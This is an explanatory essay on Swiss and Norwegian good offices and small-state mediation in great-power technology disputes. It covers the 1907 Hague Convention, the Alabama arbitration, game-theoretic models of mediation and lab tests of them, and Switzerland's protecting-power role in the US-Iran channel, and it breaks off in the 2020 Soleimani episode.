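# Switzerland's good offices and small-state mediation in great-power technology disputes

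## What good offices are, and what Switzerland and Norway offer

Good offices are help that a third party gives two disputants so that they can talk. The third party might pass on a message, lend a quiet building or send out the invitations, but it does not propose the terms of a settlement. Large states have done this work too, but Switzerland and Norway have made it a standing part of their foreign policy, with specialist staff. In May 2025, for example, Switzerland organised the meeting in Geneva between the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese Vice Premier, He Lifeng.

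Third parties can do much more than this. Some suggest terms, some establish facts, and some issue rulings that the disputants have promised to obey. A government offered help needs to know which kind it is getting, because the risks differ. A "go-between" is any third party that helps two disputants, whatever the task.

### From good offices to arbitration

In the strict sense, good offices end once the disputants are talking. The Pact of Bogotá, a 1948 treaty among American states, sets this limit. A 1992 United Nations handbook explains that under the Pact, a state that has brought the parties together takes no further action, although it may attend their negotiations if both agree. If the parties refuse to meet, the third party sees each side separately, finds out what each wants and takes each side's position to the other, sometimes by travelling between the two capitals.

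In mediation, a third party helps disputants reach agreement, partly by suggesting terms they are free to refuse. The mediator clarifies the issues, drafts proposals and looks for provisional arrangements that avoid the points still in dispute. Some mediators also provide money. The World Bank mediated between India and Pakistan over the waters of the Indus basin. When the two countries signed a treaty in 1960, the Bank and a group of other countries signed a separate agreement to finance the engineering works.

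The line between good offices and mediation moves in practice. In 1962 U Thant, then head of the United Nations, asked a moderator to help with secret talks on the future of West New Guinea, a territory in dispute between the Netherlands and Indonesia. The job was to draft an agenda for formal negotiations. According to the handbook, the moderator came to think that the secret talks would have to produce the agreement itself. Definitions have drifted along with the practice: UNU-CPR, in *Good Offices, Mediation and Convening Authority* (2024), finds that good offices have no single internationally recognised definition. (UNU-CPR is the policy research centre of the United Nations University.)

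Swiss officials use "good offices" more broadly than the Pact of Bogotá does. In *Switzerland's good offices*, the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs applies the term to everything the country does to reduce international tension and help others talk, including hosting, mediation and work as a protecting power. A protecting power looks after another state's interests, and often carries its messages, in a country with which that state has no diplomatic relations. A Swiss offer of "good offices" may or may not include suggestions for a settlement, so the recipient has to ask.

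When states disagree about what happened, the *1907 Convention for the Pacific Settlement of International Disputes*, signed at The Hague, recommends a commission of inquiry. The preamble, in the Centre for International Law's text, lists the United States, China, Switzerland and Norway among the states that sent delegates. Under Article 35, the commission's report contains only facts, and the parties decide what to do about them. Conciliation, which states developed in the following decades, combines inquiry with mediation. A commission investigates and then suggests terms.

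In arbitration, the most binding of these methods, the disputants choose the judges and agree in advance to accept their ruling. Article 38 of the Convention recommends it for legal questions, especially the interpretation of treaties. This limits its use in disputes over new technology, where the two sides have often not agreed on any rule that a judge could apply.

### Who may offer help, and what an offer commits anyone to

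Article 3 of the 1907 Convention gives every state outside a dispute the right to offer good offices or mediation on its own initiative, even after fighting has begun. The disputants may never treat the offer as "an unfriendly act". A government in a dispute may still suspect that an uninvited offer is meddling, or a hint that it is losing. But because the signatories agreed beforehand that an offer is not hostile, a small state can make one to a great power without giving formal offence.

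Refusing is just as easy. Under Article 6, good offices and mediation are only non-binding advice, and under Article 5, mediation ends once either disputant or the mediator declares that the proposals have failed. Article 7 allows mobilisation and other preparations for war to continue during mediation unless the parties agree otherwise. By the same logic, a government that accepts Swiss help in a dispute over computer chips could keep its restrictions in force during the talks.

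Article 8 describes a more unusual procedure, which the Convention calls special mediation. Each disputant picks a state to act for it, and the two chosen states deal with each other. Like seconds in a duel, they handle the argument in place of the angriest parties. The drawback is that the disputants stop all direct communication on the subject for up to thirty days.

Article 33 of the United Nations Charter requires the parties to any dispute that could endanger international peace to first seek a solution by negotiation, enquiry, mediation, conciliation, arbitration, judicial settlement, regional bodies or "other peaceful means of their own choice". Good offices are not listed by name but fall under the last phrase. The Manila Declaration of 1982, a General Assembly text on settling disputes, mentions them explicitly.

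None of these texts requires a go-between to be small, neutral or even a state. The Soviet Union lent its good offices to India and Pakistan over Kashmir in 1965. Chile and Argentina accepted a Catholic cardinal, Antonio Samorè, as mediator in 1979. O'Donoghue's *Good Offices* describes how the role has shifted over the past century from states towards the heads of international organisations, such as the UN Secretary-General. The only firm condition is that every party to the dispute must accept the go-between, and the United Nations handbook repeats it for both good offices and mediation.

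### The Alabama claims

A famous early case in Geneva, concerning the Confederate ship *Alabama*, was not an example of good offices. Britain declared itself neutral when the southern US states, the Confederacy, went to war with the federal government in 1861. A ship known at first only as number 290 was then built in Liverpool. American diplomats warned the British government about it during construction, but London's orders to detain it came too late. The ship sailed, took on its equipment and weapons near Terceira in the Azores, and began attacking American shipping for the Confederacy as the *Alabama*.

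In the Treaty of Washington of 8 May 1871, Britain and the United States agreed to submit the American claims over the *Alabama* and similar ships to five arbitrators. The US President, Queen Victoria, the King of Italy, the President of the Swiss Confederation and the Emperor of Brazil each named one, according to the award reprinted in John Bassett Moore's *Alabama Claims Arbitration 1872*. The tribunal first met in Geneva's town hall in December 1871. On 14 September 1872 it voted four to one to order Britain to pay the United States $15.5 million in gold.

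The tribunal held Britain liable for failing to use "due diligence" to stop ships leaving its ports or gathering strength in them. People often remember the case more broadly, as a penalty for supplying warships to the Confederacy. All five arbitrators held Britain responsible for the *Alabama*. By three to two, they also held it responsible for the *Shenandoah*, but only for the period after the ship had secretly taken on crew in Melbourne. They cleared Britain over several other vessels and rejected the American claim for the cost of chasing the raiders.

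This was arbitration because the arbitrators decided the matter. Britain and the United States did not need a third party to bring them to talks, since they had already negotiated a treaty that set three rules of neutral conduct for the tribunal to apply. The award declared all the claims "fully, perfectly, and finally settled". The British arbitrator, Sir Alexander Cockburn, wrote a dissent longer than all the other arbitrators' opinions combined, but it did not change the result. Switzerland played a modest part. It provided the venue, as a state offering good offices might, and its president named one of the five arbitrators.

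### Neutrality in law and in policy

The Alabama tribunal judged how a neutral state had behaved, and the duties of neutrals are now part of customary international law. The law of neutrality binds a neutral state during wars between other states, and above all forbids it to give them military support. *Neutrality* (2026), by the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs, lists four main duties. A neutral state must stay out of the war, supply neither side with troops or with arms from state stocks, keep its territory closed to both sides, and treat them equally if it restricts private exports of military equipment. In return, the warring states must respect its territory.

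Neutrality policy is what a neutral state chooses to do beyond what the law requires so that others believe in its neutrality. No treaty fixes its content. The Swiss government adjusts it to circumstances, and Swiss voters kept that flexibility in September 2026 when they rejected a stricter definition.

The law of neutrality applies only to armed conflict between states. While the United States and China are at peace, a dispute between them over chips or AI triggers none of the four wartime duties, so Switzerland could side with one of them on export rules without breaching any. Whether both powers still see it as impartial depends on its policy: which sanctions it joins, whose technology it buys and what its ministers say in public. Legal neutrality gives Switzerland a reputation to draw on, but it leaves most of this conduct unregulated.

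Besides neutrality, the ministry advertises its 170 diplomatic and consular posts in more than 100 countries, its peace promotion specialists in around 20 of them, and the cluster of UN bodies and missions in Geneva. It also acknowledges that good offices serve the national interest, since an export economy depends on a stable world.

### Why disputants accept Norway

Norway helped to found NATO, the Western military alliance, in 1949, and so cannot claim neutrality. In a 2025 white paper to parliament, *Norway's efforts for peace and conflict resolution in a troubled world*, its government states that Norway has chosen a side in Russia's war against Ukraine and rules out any role there as an impartial facilitator. Elsewhere, Norway offers impartiality, meaning that it favours neither party in a particular process while keeping its alliances and its views on human rights.

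Norway also appeals to parties for more practical reasons. In the chapter *The core of Norwegian peace and conflict diplomacy*, the government puts the 2025 budget for peace and reconciliation at 395 million kroner, under one per cent of what the foreign ministry spends on humanitarian work and development. That is little for a state, but enough to pay for flights, hotels, security and experts at short notice. Norway's patience matters at least as much. It has worked with the Philippine government and communist rebels since 2001, and it spent almost three years sounding out the two sides in Venezuela before they signed a letter of intent in 2021. Norway is also discreet, and several parties have told the government that they chose it because it does not need to advertise its part.

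Non-governmental organisations are often involved in a peace process before governments are. The Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs writes in *Hallmarks of Norway's peace and conflict resolution efforts* that Norwegian aid and church organisations have opened the way into many peace processes. Such organisations are also useful when a government wants to keep its distance from talks. In 2005 Spain informally asked the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a private mediation organisation, to contact the Basque armed group ETA. Norway and Switzerland supported the organisation by providing safe meeting places and transport. The talks never produced a final agreement, though ETA gave up its armed activity in 2011.

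Contacts of this kind often begin as what diplomats call track-two talks, which are between experts who have no authority to commit their governments. These talks let each side explore what the other might accept, and a government can disown them if they go badly. But because the experts cannot make commitments, the talks come to nothing unless officials eventually take over.

The Oslo channel of 1993 between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) is the model case of that handover, although the PLO was not a state. The Israel State Archives, in *Secret negotiations with the PLO and the signing of the Declaration*, trace it to a conversation in 1992 between the Israeli politician Yossi Beilin and Terje Rød-Larsen, head of the Norwegian research institute Fafo. Israeli law forbade contact with the PLO until January 1993. That month two Israeli academics, Yair Hirschfeld and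 Ron Pundak, met a senior PLO official, Ahmed Qurei, at a manor house near Sarpsborg in Norway. By 21 March they had a joint draft of a declaration of principles. No Israeli official joined them until 20 May, when the head of the foreign ministry did, and an experienced government lawyer followed. The Norwegians hosted, passed messages between rounds and kept the US government informed by secure telephone. The parties signed the declaration in Washington on 13 September. Waage (2005), in *Norway's Role in the Middle East Peace Talks*, shows that Norway moved from low-key facilitator to active mediator as the talks became official.

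The Oslo channel is weaker evidence of Norwegian even-handedness than its fame suggests. *'Peacemaking Is a Risky Business'*, a project page of the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), calls Norway's long-standing bonds with Israel, the stronger party, the most important precondition for its role. Waage explains that the PLO had its own reasons to accept, because the channel brought the marginalised organisation back to the centre and gave its leader, Yasser Arafat, direct control of the Palestinian side.

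Norway's record is a limited guide to disputes between great powers, for two reasons. Most of the conflicts in it are civil wars. The Norwegian government also observes that a facilitator often needs a strong state behind it to press the parties or offer them incentives, a role the United States has played in many processes. In a dispute between the United States and China, that backer would be one of the disputants. Alliances can also get in the way. In 2011, Norway secretly brought together envoys of the Gaddafi regime and the opposition while Norwegian jets were bombing Libya as part of NATO's campaign. The regime's envoys trusted the Norwegian diplomats enough to come, but the talks failed, partly because other NATO members would not support negotiations unless Gaddafi first agreed to step down.

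### Technology disputes and the tasks of a go-between

A technology dispute is a disagreement between governments over who may build, hold, sell or use a technology, and over how to verify compliance. The oldest kind concerns arms control, mainly of nuclear weapons and nuclear tests. Others concern export controls, which are government limits on selling technology such as advanced chips abroad; cyber operations, which are intrusions into another country's computer networks; and the development and military use of AI. These kinds overlap, since limits on chip sales also limit AI.

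Norway has done some work in this field. In 2023 it hosted a confidential meeting between Iran's deputy foreign minister and senior diplomats from France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the European Union, the first since nuclear talks in Vienna broke down the previous autumn. The Norwegian government says the meeting slowed a deterioration in relations. That would be a modest result, and outsiders can hardly check it.

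A go-between in such a dispute can take on four tasks:

- carrying messages between governments that do not speak, or that need a second route because they distrust the first;
- hosting talks, which includes the venue, security, secrecy and the many small decisions that might make one side feel slighted;
- proposing texts and chairing negotiations;
- supplying measurements that both sides can accept, and testing methods of inspection before anyone has to rely on them.

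Good offices include carrying messages and hosting talks. A chair who starts to suggest terms or draft a compromise becomes a mediator. The closest precedent for technical work is the Hague commission of inquiry, whose members in naval cases were mostly senior naval officers and jurists. Article 9 of the 1907 Convention limited inquiry to disputes involving "neither honour nor vital interests", and few governments would put nuclear weapons or advanced AI in that class. A go-between has more room if it works on the instruments and methods of verification (checking by agreed means that a party does what it has promised) before either side has accused the other.

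## Deciding whether a go-between can help, and which kind

In a dispute between two governments, there is usually a settlement both would prefer to a fight, because fighting destroys part of what they are fighting over. A go-between is useful only if something stops them from reaching that settlement on their own, and the right kind of help depends on the obstacle.

A common obstacle is private information, which is what one side knows about its own strength or intentions and the other cannot observe. A government negotiating limits on a new technology knows how far its own laboratories have got, while its rival has to guess. Telling the rival does not solve the problem. A government that is behind would win larger concessions if its rival believed it was ahead, so the rival discounts every claim to be ahead, including the true ones. The political scientist James Fearon used this reasoning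 in 1995 to explain how states can end up in wars that leave both worse off.

### A model of talks when strength is secret

Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015) present a simple mathematical model of the problem in *Mediation and Peace*. Two sides dispute a prize worth 1. Each side is either strong or weak, and only it knows which. If they fight, the prize shrinks, and a strong side does better on average against a weak one. "War" in the model can stand for other breakdowns that harm both sides, such as strikes and court cases. In a technology dispute, it might represent a trade cut-off that damages both countries' industries.

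Suppose that war leaves 0.8 of the prize for the winner, that a strong side beats a weak one 75% of the time, and that each side has a 40% chance of being strong. A strong side then expects 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6 from fighting a weak one, and the weak side expects 0.2. Two sides of equal strength expect 0.4 each.

A strong side that doesn't know its opponent's strength has a 60% chance of facing a weak one and a 40% chance of facing another strong one. It expects (0.6 × 0.6) + (0.4 × 0.4) = 0.52 from fighting, so it refuses an equal split, which gives it only 0.5. A weak side expects just 0.32 from fighting and would accept half. If someone proposes an equal split without knowing who is strong, the proposal succeeds only when both sides are weak, or 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time.

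A lopsided proposal does better. If one side, chosen in advance, gets 0.6 and the other gets 0.4, the first side accepts whether it is strong or weak and the second accepts if it is weak, so the proposal fails only 40% of the time. It would be hard to get governments to agree to this in practice, since none wants the smaller share for no stated reason.

The two sides could instead report their strength to each other before dividing the prize. They would split it equally if their reports matched, and otherwise the side that reported being strong would get 0.6. Both sides would accept this division if both told the truth. But a weak side expects 0.46 if it tells the truth and 0.56 if it claims to be strong, because bluffing gets it 0.6 against a weak opponent and 0.5 against a strong one. Every weak side would therefore bluff, and the reports would carry no information.

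A weak side has no reason to bluff if the talks collapse often enough when both sides claim to be strong, because it then risks a fight with an opponent that really is strong, a fight in which it expects a share of only 0.2. In this example the talks have to collapse five times in six, which lowers the bluffer's expected share to 0.46, the same as for telling the truth. The drawback is that two sides that are both strong, and both honest about it, usually end up fighting. Such pairs occur 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time, and five-sixths of them fight, which is about 13% of all cases. In the model, a lottery that both sides can see decides whether the talks collapse. It represents the unpredictable way real talks break down when both sides insist that they are winning.

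### What a mediator adds

A mediator can lower the risk further by hearing each side in private and withholding some of what it learns. Hörner and colleagues work out the best rule for such a mediator. With the numbers above, it works as follows:

- When both sides say they are weak, the mediator recommends an equal split.
- When one says it is strong and the other weak, the mediator recommends 0.6 for the strong side three times in four, and an equal split the fourth time.
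- When both say they are strong, the mediator recommends an equal split three times in eight and otherwise gives up, which leads to war.

A strong side would reject half if it knew that its opponent was weak. Under this rule, a strong side that is offered half knows only that its opponent is equally likely to be weak or strong. Fighting would bring it 0.6 against a weak opponent and 0.4 against a strong one, for an average of 0.5. This equals the mediator's offer, and in the model the strong side accepts.

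The secrecy makes honesty more attractive to a weak side. An honest weak side now gets 0.425 on average against a strong one, up from 0.4, and a bluffer gets 0.575 from a weak opponent, down from 0.6. The mediator can therefore deter bluffing with fewer collapses, five in eight instead of five in six when both sides claim strength. The overall risk of war falls to five-eighths of 16%, or 10%.

| Procedure | Chance of war in the example |
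|---|---|
| Equal split, proposed without any reports | 64% |
| 0.6 for one side and 0.4 for the other, proposed without any reports | 40% |
| Honest reports made directly to each other | 13.3% |
| Confidential reports to a mediator | 10% |

Most of the improvement comes from getting the two sides to exchange honest reports. The mediator adds a little over three percentage points. Even so, the result is encouraging for small states, because this mediator has no money, no threats and no intelligence of its own. Hörner and colleagues also show that an arbitrator with the power to enforce a settlement could not reduce the risk of war any further. However, the model ends when both sides accept a division and assumes that they keep to it, which real governments often do not.

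The advantage also depends on how likely each side is to be strong. If the other numbers in the example stay the same, a mediator improves on direct talks only when that chance is between one-third and one-half. Below one-third, direct talks do just as well. At one-half or above, even a strong side fears meeting another strong side enough to accept an equal split immediately. A government deciding whether to offer mediation cannot measure these probabilities. As a rough guide, secrecy helps most when each side thinks the other may well be strong but is far from sure.

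Whether a mediator can help also depends on what each side is hiding. *Mediation and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2012) describes an earlier result by Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay, who found that when each side hides its own cost of fighting, a mediator achieves nothing that direct talks could not. Learning a rival's military strength can change a government's mind about fighting because that strength affects what both sides would get from a war, while a rival's cost of fighting affects only the rival's own result. By this reasoning, a mediator in a dispute over chips can do more when a country is hiding how capable its industry is than when it is hiding how much economic pain its leaders would accept.

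Meirowitz and colleagues also address the worry that good mediation encourages states to arm, since strong sides get better offers. They add an earlier stage to the model in which each side secretly decides whether to build up its strength. Mediation still does as well as an ideal institution that can enforce its rulings and accounts for the arms build-up. Mediation also does better than direct talks when arming costs little.

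The most doubtful assumption is that the mediator will quit when its rule requires it to. When both sides claim to be strong, the mediator in the example knows that an equal split would suit them both better than war. It must still quit more often than not, because otherwise every weak side would bluff. In *Which Side Are You On?* (2003), Kydd objected to earlier models of this type on the grounds that no real mediator who wanted to prevent a conflict would deliberately let one happen. Hörner and colleagues reply that mediators and disputants often recognise the value of a credible threat to quit, but they accept that a mediator who cannot make such a threat is no better than direct talks. This is a problem for Norway, whose patience with long peace processes makes it hard to convince anyone that it is about to quit.

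### Testing the model in the laboratory

*Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020) tested the theory on 144 people, mostly students at Columbia University and Barnard College. Pairs of participants bargained over 100 points. If they failed to agree, only 70 points were left. A strong participant paired with a weak one got all 70, and two of equal strength got 35 each. In half the sessions each participant had a one-in-two chance of being strong, and in the other half a one-in-three chance.

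Each participant played 20 rounds of direct talks and 20 rounds with a computer as mediator, with a new random opponent each time. At the start of each round, participants could claim to be strong, claim to be weak or stay silent. In direct talks the message went to the opponent, and both sides then demanded 30, 50 or 70 points or walked out. In mediated rounds the message went only to the computer, which applied the best rule from the theory. That rule stayed on a screen throughout, so everyone knew how the computer would use their messages. In further rounds, other participants acted as mediators, with no training and no fixed rule.

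| | One-in-two chance of being strong | One-in-three chance of being strong |
|---|---|---|
| Weak participants who admitted it: direct talks | 31% | 30% |
| Weak participants who admitted it: human mediator | 38% | 49% |
| Weak participants who admitted it: computer mediator | 57% | 64% |
| Peaceful outcomes: direct talks | 57% | 49% |
| Peaceful outcomes: human mediator | 50% | 40% |
| Peaceful outcomes: computer mediator | 55% | 46% |
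| Peaceful outcomes the theory allows with the computer | 87.5% | 78% |

Confidentiality made weak participants much more honest, as the theory predicts, but it did not produce more peace. The small differences between direct talks and the computer mediator could have been due to chance, and the untrained human mediators did worse than either.

Casella and colleagues trace the failure to different causes in the two sets of sessions. Where the chance of being strong was one in two, the computer's rule relied on concealment, which even a little bluffing could undermine. In their worked example, a strong side that is offered half expects to do equally well by accepting or fighting. If one weak side in ten bluffs, the chance that the opponent is weak rises from 50% to about 51%, and fighting becomes slightly better. In the laboratory, far more than one in ten weak participants bluffed, and strong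 participants who had reported their strength honestly rejected over a third of the equal splits they were offered. Only 5 of the 72 participants in these sessions always behaved as the theory prescribes.

When the chance was one in three, the computer's rule concealed nothing, and this weakness did not arise. But in these sessions some strong participants claimed to be weak and then rejected the small shares the computer recommended for them. They lost nothing, because a strong participant could get 70 points from a weak one in either peace or war. The opponent, who would have had 30 points in a settlement, got none. In both sets of sessions, participants caused a great deal of conflict through choices that lost them few or no points.

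Experienced diplomats might do better than students, but they would face the same arithmetic and could never be sure that nobody was bluffing. A small state should therefore not count on a finely balanced scheme of partial disclosure. The more dependable finding is that people will admit to a mediator what they hide from an opponent. The go-between then has to use those admissions in a way that does not depend on everyone being truthful.

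Other experiments give mixed results on whether mediators produce more agreements. In *Mediating International Crises* (Wilkenfeld, Asal and colleagues, 2003), people acting out international crises reached agreement more often with a mediator. Those mediators were people trained to follow particular styles, so they could do more than issue a number. In *When Does Mediation Work?* (Brunetti, Ferreira and Tarroux), pairs bargained after a task in which nobody could tell whether effort or luck explained the better performance. A neutral mediator's recommendation did not consistently produce more agreements, faster ones or fairer ones. In the preliminary results, bargainers who trusted the mediator did better on all three counts. This does not prove that trust in the mediator made the difference, because trusting people may simply be easier to reach agreement with.

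### Whether the go-between should be neutral

The mediator in these models gets all its information from the disputants. Some go-betweens also have information from their own diplomats or intelligence services, and use it to warn one side about the other. Kydd argues that the side being warned will not believe a go-between that only wants peace, because such a go-between has a reason to exaggerate the danger.

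In an example that uses Kydd's numbers, one government holds 60% of something valuable and its rival holds 40%. The first government would have a 40% chance of winning a war, but it does not know how damaging the rival would find one. There is an even chance that the rival would rather fight than accept the present division. A go-between has seen a sign, correct 60% of the time, that the rival is unlikely to fight.

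If the go-between reports this truthfully and the first government believes it, that government's best response is to make a modest concession and keep 50% for itself. The go-between then puts the risk of war at 20%. If the go-between lies and warns that the rival is probably ready to fight, the first government keeps only about 42%, and the risk drops to 3.3%. A go-between that cares only about peace will therefore issue the warning whatever it has learned. The first government can work this out, so it will ignore the warning even when it is true.

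A go-between that also wants the first government to keep a large share has a reason not to exaggerate the danger, since a false alarm would make that government give away too much. With these numbers, and if war would harm both of them equally, the go-between does best by being honest only if it values the government's share at least 78% and at most about 138% as much as the government itself does. Above that upper limit, it would hide a real danger to prevent a concession.

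Kydd illustrates the argument with two attempts at mediation. In 1982, after Argentina had seized the Falkland Islands, the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to tell the Argentine leader, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight. Galtieri replied, "The British won't fight." The warning was accurate, but Haig sympathised with Britain and would have had reason to give it even if it were false. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade during NATO's bombing campaign, and a Russian source later said that Moscow had told the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milošević, to take the threat of a ground attack seriously. Russia was close to Serbia, and Milošević accepted NATO's terms. Two cases cannot settle the matter, and Kydd notes that another scholar doubts both that Russia still sided with Milošević by then and that the threat of invasion persuaded him.

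Kydd's argument applies to a go-between who urges one side to give way and offers only its word as evidence. A courier who passes on a sealed letter makes no claim about its contents, and a host who provides a building does not need to be believed about anyone's readiness to fight. A technical institute that publishes measurements can let both sides check them, so they need not take its word. Switzerland faces Kydd's problem only when it tells one power what the other will do.

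Neutrality also has advantages that Kydd's model leaves out, because the model begins when the go-between is already involved. Oran Young, an American political scientist, argued in 1967 that disputants have to see a third party as impartial before it can play a meaningful role. A neutral go-between is also easier to trust with secrets. The mediator described by Hörner and colleagues works only if a weak side can admit its weakness without its opponent finding out, and a government will hesitate to confide in its opponent's ally.

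Disputants sometimes choose a partisan go-between. Volt Switzerland's *Neutrality initiative*, a party briefing that leans against stricter neutrality in the September 2026 vote, points out that Russia negotiated over Black Sea grain exports through Türkiye, a NATO member that supplied drones to Ukraine. The briefing also summarises the work of Saadia Touval, a scholar of Middle East diplomacy, who found that governments often prefer a mediator with influence over the other side because such a mediator may be able to make a deal hold. A neutral state has little such influence, so it is better suited to carrying messages, hosting and keeping confidences than to persuading a great power to back down.

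### What happened in past crises

The main source of statistics on these questions is the International Crisis Behavior project, a database of crises between states since 1918. Third parties mediated 30% of the crises up to 2001, and 46% of those between 1990 and 2001. States acting on their own made up fewer than a third of the mediators. According to Wilkenfeld and colleagues, mediated crises in the database ended in agreement more often than unmediated ones. In civil wars, the political scientist Barbara Walter found that governments and rebels were 39% more likely to bargain successfully when they had a mediator.

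*Mediation Style and Crisis Outcomes* (Beardsley, Biswas and colleagues, 2006) used the same database to compare three styles of mediation. In facilitation, the third party mainly helps the two sides communicate, which is close to good offices in the strict sense. In formulation, it also proposes solutions, and in manipulation, it uses rewards or threats. Manipulation did most to produce formal agreements and calm the immediate crisis, while facilitation did most to reduce tension afterwards.

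Later work has weakened that last finding, which would suit Switzerland and Norway. In *Sticks and carrots for peace*, Ruhe and Volg (2021) re-examined the published evidence that manipulative mediation makes peace less stable later, and found the opposite. Crises in which a mediator had used pressure or rewards were more likely to stay settled than crises with no mediator, although the difference faded after several years. Lighter forms of mediation had no visible relationship with later stability. Beardsley accepted in his response, *Clarifying the mediation dilemma* (2021), that lighter mediation does less for stability than his original analysis had suggested.

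Other studies compare neutral and biased mediators. Svensson (2009), in *Who Brings Which Peace?*, argues that neutral mediators, who mainly want to end the war, tend to hurry the parties towards a deal at the expense of its quality. Biased mediators take more care to protect their own side in the agreement. In Svensson's results, neutral mediators were less likely to bring about agreements with lasting political arrangements, such as power-sharing. A critical review published by E-International Relations objects that this approach judges mediators almost entirely by the texts that parties sign. It adds that studies covering short periods favour mediators who use pressure, because they get signatures faster.

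Christopher Gelpi's research on mediation by state leaders from 1918 to 1988 gives Kydd's theory some support. When the mediator was an ally of the government that had started the crisis, that government gained less. This fits the idea that states listen to their friends, but it also fits a simpler explanation that Kydd mentions, which is that many of these mediators were great powers that could reward or punish their allies.

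All of these comparisons are weakened by the fact that mediated disputes are not a random sample of disputes. Pospieszna and Schneider (2014), in *Dispute or Mediator*, confirm this across all attempts to mediate civil wars between 1945 and 2004. Svensson found that the parties to civil wars accept mediation only in the most damaging conflicts, although this did not hold for disputes between states.

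An invented example shows how badly this can distort the figures. Suppose a mediator raises the chance of agreement by ten percentage points, from 20% to 30% in hard disputes and from 60% to 70% in easy ones. If 80 of 100 mediated disputes are hard, 38 of the 100 will end in agreement. If only 20 of 100 unmediated disputes are hard, 52 of the 100 will. Mediation will appear to do harm even though it helps in both kinds of dispute. It can also appear more effective than it is, if mediators accept only disputes that are nearly settled.

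Researchers can correct for measurable features of a dispute, such as the number of deaths, but how much the leaders wanted a deal is hard to measure. Light mediation may therefore show no link to later stability either because it achieves little or because it is used where little else is possible. The statistics also come from wars and military crises, and include few disputes, if any, in which two great powers argued mainly over a technology, so they are a poor basis for predicting what a Swiss offer would achieve in one.

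### Questions to ask before offering help

A government deciding whether to offer or accept help can learn more from the details of its own case than from these averages. Five questions cover most of the details that matter.

*Is there private information that matters?* If both governments already understand each other's strength and simply want incompatible things, a mediator has no private information to convey. If they are unsure of each other, the kind of help they need depends on what they are unsure about. Technical work may be more useful than confidential conversations when instruments can measure the thing in doubt, but private meetings are better when the doubt is about intentions.

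Two governments may agree to meet but want to discuss different subjects. When American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans came to talk about the risks of AI, and the Chinese also complained about American technology restrictions. In such cases a go-between can help most before the meeting, by asking each side separately what it is willing to discuss and looking for an agenda both can accept. If there is no such agenda, it is better to find out at this stage.

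*Can they already talk directly?* Two governments with working embassies and regular calls between ministers do not need a third state to carry messages. They may still want a second channel for messages too sensitive for the first, or a private place to try out ideas. But messages sent through different channels can conflict, and officials can play one channel off against the other. A third state should be able to name something its channel would do that the existing ones do not.

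The choice of go-between depends partly on whether both sides would believe it on the subject at hand, which can vary by task. Both might trust Switzerland to keep a secret or guard a building, but not to judge the other's military plans. If the job is to persuade one side to give way, a friend of that side may do it better than a neutral state, which can help most by suggesting a suitable friend.

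*Does the deal need enforcement that a small state lacks?* Some agreements need little enforcement. Once two governments have agreed on a telephone line for emergencies, neither gains much by cutting it. A promise to stop developing a profitable or militarily useful technology needs more, because each side gains by cheating if the other complies. A small state can help the parties detect cheating, but it cannot punish a great power for it. Such a deal will hold only if each power can respond to a breach by withdrawing something the other wants to keep.

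## Carrying messages between governments that do not speak

When two governments break off diplomatic relations, they close their embassies, but each usually still has citizens and property in the other's country. They may also need to reach each other urgently. A protecting power takes over some of the embassies' work.

### How a protecting power gets its mandate

Under Articles 45 and 46 of the *1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations* (Centre for International Law text), a state that has withdrawn its embassy can ask a third state to look after its interests. The third state must be willing, and the country where it will work must consent beforehand. Any of the three governments can therefore block the arrangement, as Russia did when it refused to let Switzerland represent Ukraine in Moscow. Switzerland may also offer its services before being asked, according to the Swiss Federal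 Department of Foreign Affairs.

Each mandate covers only one state's interests in the other. Switzerland represents the United States in Iran, but Pakistan represents Iran in Washington (Welti 2026, *Switzerland's former ambassador to Iran*). Two states can also choose the same protecting power, as Russia and Georgia did with Switzerland in 2009.

Under Article 45, the protecting power can take custody of the embassy building, its contents and its archives, and can protect the absent state's interests and citizens. The host country must respect and protect the building even in wartime. The Convention does not list carrying messages as a separate task, but other articles make it practical. Article 27 lets an embassy exchange coded messages with its own government and its other embassies, and forbids the host country to open the embassy's diplomatic bag. Under Article 41, an embassy conducts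 official business through the host's foreign ministry unless the two agree on another ministry.

A message from Washington to Tehran goes from American officials to Swiss diplomats, then to the Swiss embassy in Tehran, and finally to the Iranian foreign ministry. The last step is a weak point if the ministry does not control the people with the weapons.

The Convention has no rule on who vouches for the wording. If the sender writes the text, the sender answers for it, and the Swiss diplomat vouches only for its origin and that it has not been altered. The Swiss ministry calls this a "postman service". Responsibility is less clear when a diplomat helps write the message or reports a conversation. In 2003 the Swiss ambassador in Tehran, Tim Guldimann, faxed Washington an outline of a broad US-Iran settlement, with a covering note on how far Iran's leaders supported it. Richard Armitage, then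 deputy secretary of state, later said that the Americans could not tell which parts were Iran's and which were the ambassador's. The United States did not take up the proposal.

During the Second World War Switzerland held 200 mandates, according to Swissinfo, the international service of the Swiss public broadcaster. Welti puts the number of countries it represented at up to 35. The two figures are compatible, because a country at war with many others needs representation in many capitals. In 2025 the Swiss ministry listed eight mandates:

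- the United States in Iran;
- Iran in Egypt and in Canada;
- Russia in Georgia, and Georgia in Russia;
- Ecuador in Mexico and in Venezuela, and Mexico in Ecuador.

### The US-Iran channel before 2026

Iranian students seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979 and took its staff hostage. The United States broke off relations in April 1980, and in May Switzerland accepted a mandate to represent US interests in Iran. Swiss diplomats have since provided consular services, carried messages between the two governments and helped with prisoner exchanges. Roland Rino Büchel, a Swiss member of parliament quoted in Swissinfo's *Debate flares over Swiss protecting power mandate in Iran*, considers the mandate overrated and says most of the work is consular.

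The best-documented messages date from January 2020. On 3 January, an American strike in Baghdad killed Qassem Soleimani, a senior Iranian general. Within hours, the White House sent an encrypted fax to a machine in a sealed room of the Swiss embassy in Tehran, warning Iran not to escalate. The Swiss ambassador, Markus Leitner, delivered it by hand to the Iranian foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, early that morning. Zarif first responded by calling the US Secretary of State a "bully". The Wall Street Journal uncovered the story, and The Times of Israel summarises it in *Swiss back channel helped defuse US-Iran tensions after Soleimani strike*.

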